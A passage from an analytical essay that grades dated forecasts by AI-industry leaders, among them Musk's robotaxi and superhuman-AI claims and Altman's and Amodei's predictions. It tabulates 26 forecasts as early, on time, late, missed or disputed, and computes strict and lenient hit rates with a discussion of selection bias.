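Most of the industry forecasts so far come from cases known for fast progress. A fair list also needs well-known failures, and two of them came from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI.

In March 2024, Musk wrote on X that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", meaning by the end of 2025. The two-year scorecard lists his date for human-level AI as the end of 2026, so by his own later account it had not arrived on time.

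At Tesla's Autonomy Day for investors in April 2019, Musk said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. He expected a software update to turn cars that customers already owned into driverless taxis. Tesla offered no robotaxi service in 2020 and started its first, on a small scale, in Austin in June 2025.

Altman's forecast about agents is harder to grade and is best marked as disputed. In his essay *Reflections*, published in January 2025, he wrote that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and materially change the output of companies. Programmers did start giving agents real work, and by the autumn AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code. But AGI Friday found that autumn that agents sent to do tasks on the internet mostly failed, and Harris concluded in March 2026 that an AI coworker that could simply join a team had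 not arrived. The first agents probably did join the workforce in 2025, but nobody has shown that they materially changed what companies produced, except perhaps at companies that build AI. The word "may" also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

### The industry forecasts together

The table below lists the dated forecasts by people in the industry, with compound statements split into separate forecasts. "Early" means the event came before the forecast date, and "on time" means it came in the named year or before a stated deadline. "Late" means it came afterwards, and "missed" means the latest evidence still doesn't show it. "Disputed" means the verdict depends on how one reads the forecast or on unpublished data.

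| Forecaster | Forecast | Timing error (years) | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson, about 1981 | Computer chess champion after 2001 | −4 or lower | Early |
| Levy, 1986 | Computer chess champion in 1994 or 1997 | +3 or 0 | Disputed |
| Levy, 1989 | Computer chess champion in 2014 | −17 | Early |
| Hsu, 2007 | World-champion Go within 10 years | −1.6 | On time |
| Hassabis, 2015 | Go "solved" by about 2016 | 0 | On time |
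| Musk, 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | over +5 | Missed |
| DeepMind, 2021 | 100 million protein structures in "the coming months" | unclear | Disputed |
| Amodei, 2023 | AI like an educated person for an hour, in 2–3 years | untested | Disputed |
| Harmonic's leaders, undated | IMO gold in 2025, "maybe 2024" | 0 | On time |
| Harmonic's leaders, undated | A Millennium problem in 2028 or 2029 | −2 or −3 | Early |
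| Harmonic's leaders, undated | Navier–Stokes perhaps in 2026 | 0 | On time |
| Harmonic's leaders, undated | Riemann Hypothesis "maybe 2029" | −3 | Early |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 | positive | Missed |
| Murati, June 2024 | PhD-level AI for specific tasks by December 2025 | −1.25 on GPQA | Disputed |
| Amodei, November 2024 | 90% on SWE-bench by November 2025 | +0.4 | Late |
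| Altman, January 2025 | First agents join the workforce in 2025 | unclear | Disputed |
| Humanity's Last Exam organisers, 2025 | Over 50% "plausible" by end of 2025 | unclear | Disputed |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AI-designed drugs in trials by end of 2025 | +0.9 so far | Missed |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Agent like a mid-level engineer in 2025 | no test | Disputed |
| Altman, February 2025 | Price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year | no single figure | Disputed |
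| Altman, February 2025 | "Maybe" first in competitive programming by end of 2025 | −0.3 at the ICPC | Disputed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | over +0.7 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI might write nearly all code by March 2026 | unclear | Disputed |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI does half of Meta's development in about a year | no data | Disputed |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI finds novel insights in 2026 | 0 by the easy test | Disputed |
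| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated research intern by September 2026 | 0 by its own test | Disputed |

Several forecasts are still open and stay out of the count:

- Isomorphic's first human trial by the end of 2026
- Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 for AI better than almost all humans at almost everything
- OpenAI's automated researcher by March 2028
- Altman's and Hassabis's dates for artificial general intelligence

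Undated claims, such as LeCun's about text and physical facts, are also missing. So are expectations that people described only afterwards, such as Wei's doubts about olympiad gold in 2025.

Of the 26 forecasts, four events came early, four came on time and one came late. Four forecasts missed, and 13 are disputed. A strict reading counts every disputed forecast as a failure, and a lenient one counts every disputed forecast as a success:

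strict hit rate = 8 ÷ 26 ≈ 31%

lenient hit rate = 21 ÷ 26 ≈ 81%

The range is much wider than for the State of AI Report because half of these forecasts are disputed, while only 19% of the report's were partial hits. Unlike most company leaders, Benaich's team wrote its predictions to be graded.

Both rates also depend on which predictions are included. Four of the eight clear hits come from the roughly transcribed conversation between Harmonic's leaders. Without it, the strict rate falls to 18% and the lenient rate to 77%. Adding forecasters who are hard to classify or just outside the industry changes the rates less. With Coulom's and Levy's forecasts about Go and both halves of Schmidt's statement, the strict rate is 33% and the lenient rate is 80%.

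These figures can't show how often the industry is right, because the forecasts aren't a random sample. The search began with cases where AI had advanced quickly, which favoured hits, and then added Musk's forecasts because they were famous misses. Company leaders have made many more forecasts in interviews, earnings calls and posts, and most of those forecasts aren't on any list.

The formula for selection shows that the industry's true rate could be far from the strict 31%. It would be 10% if hits were four times as likely as failures to get onto the list, and 64% if failures were four times as likely as hits. Nobody knows which is closer, since that would require counting forgotten forecasts.
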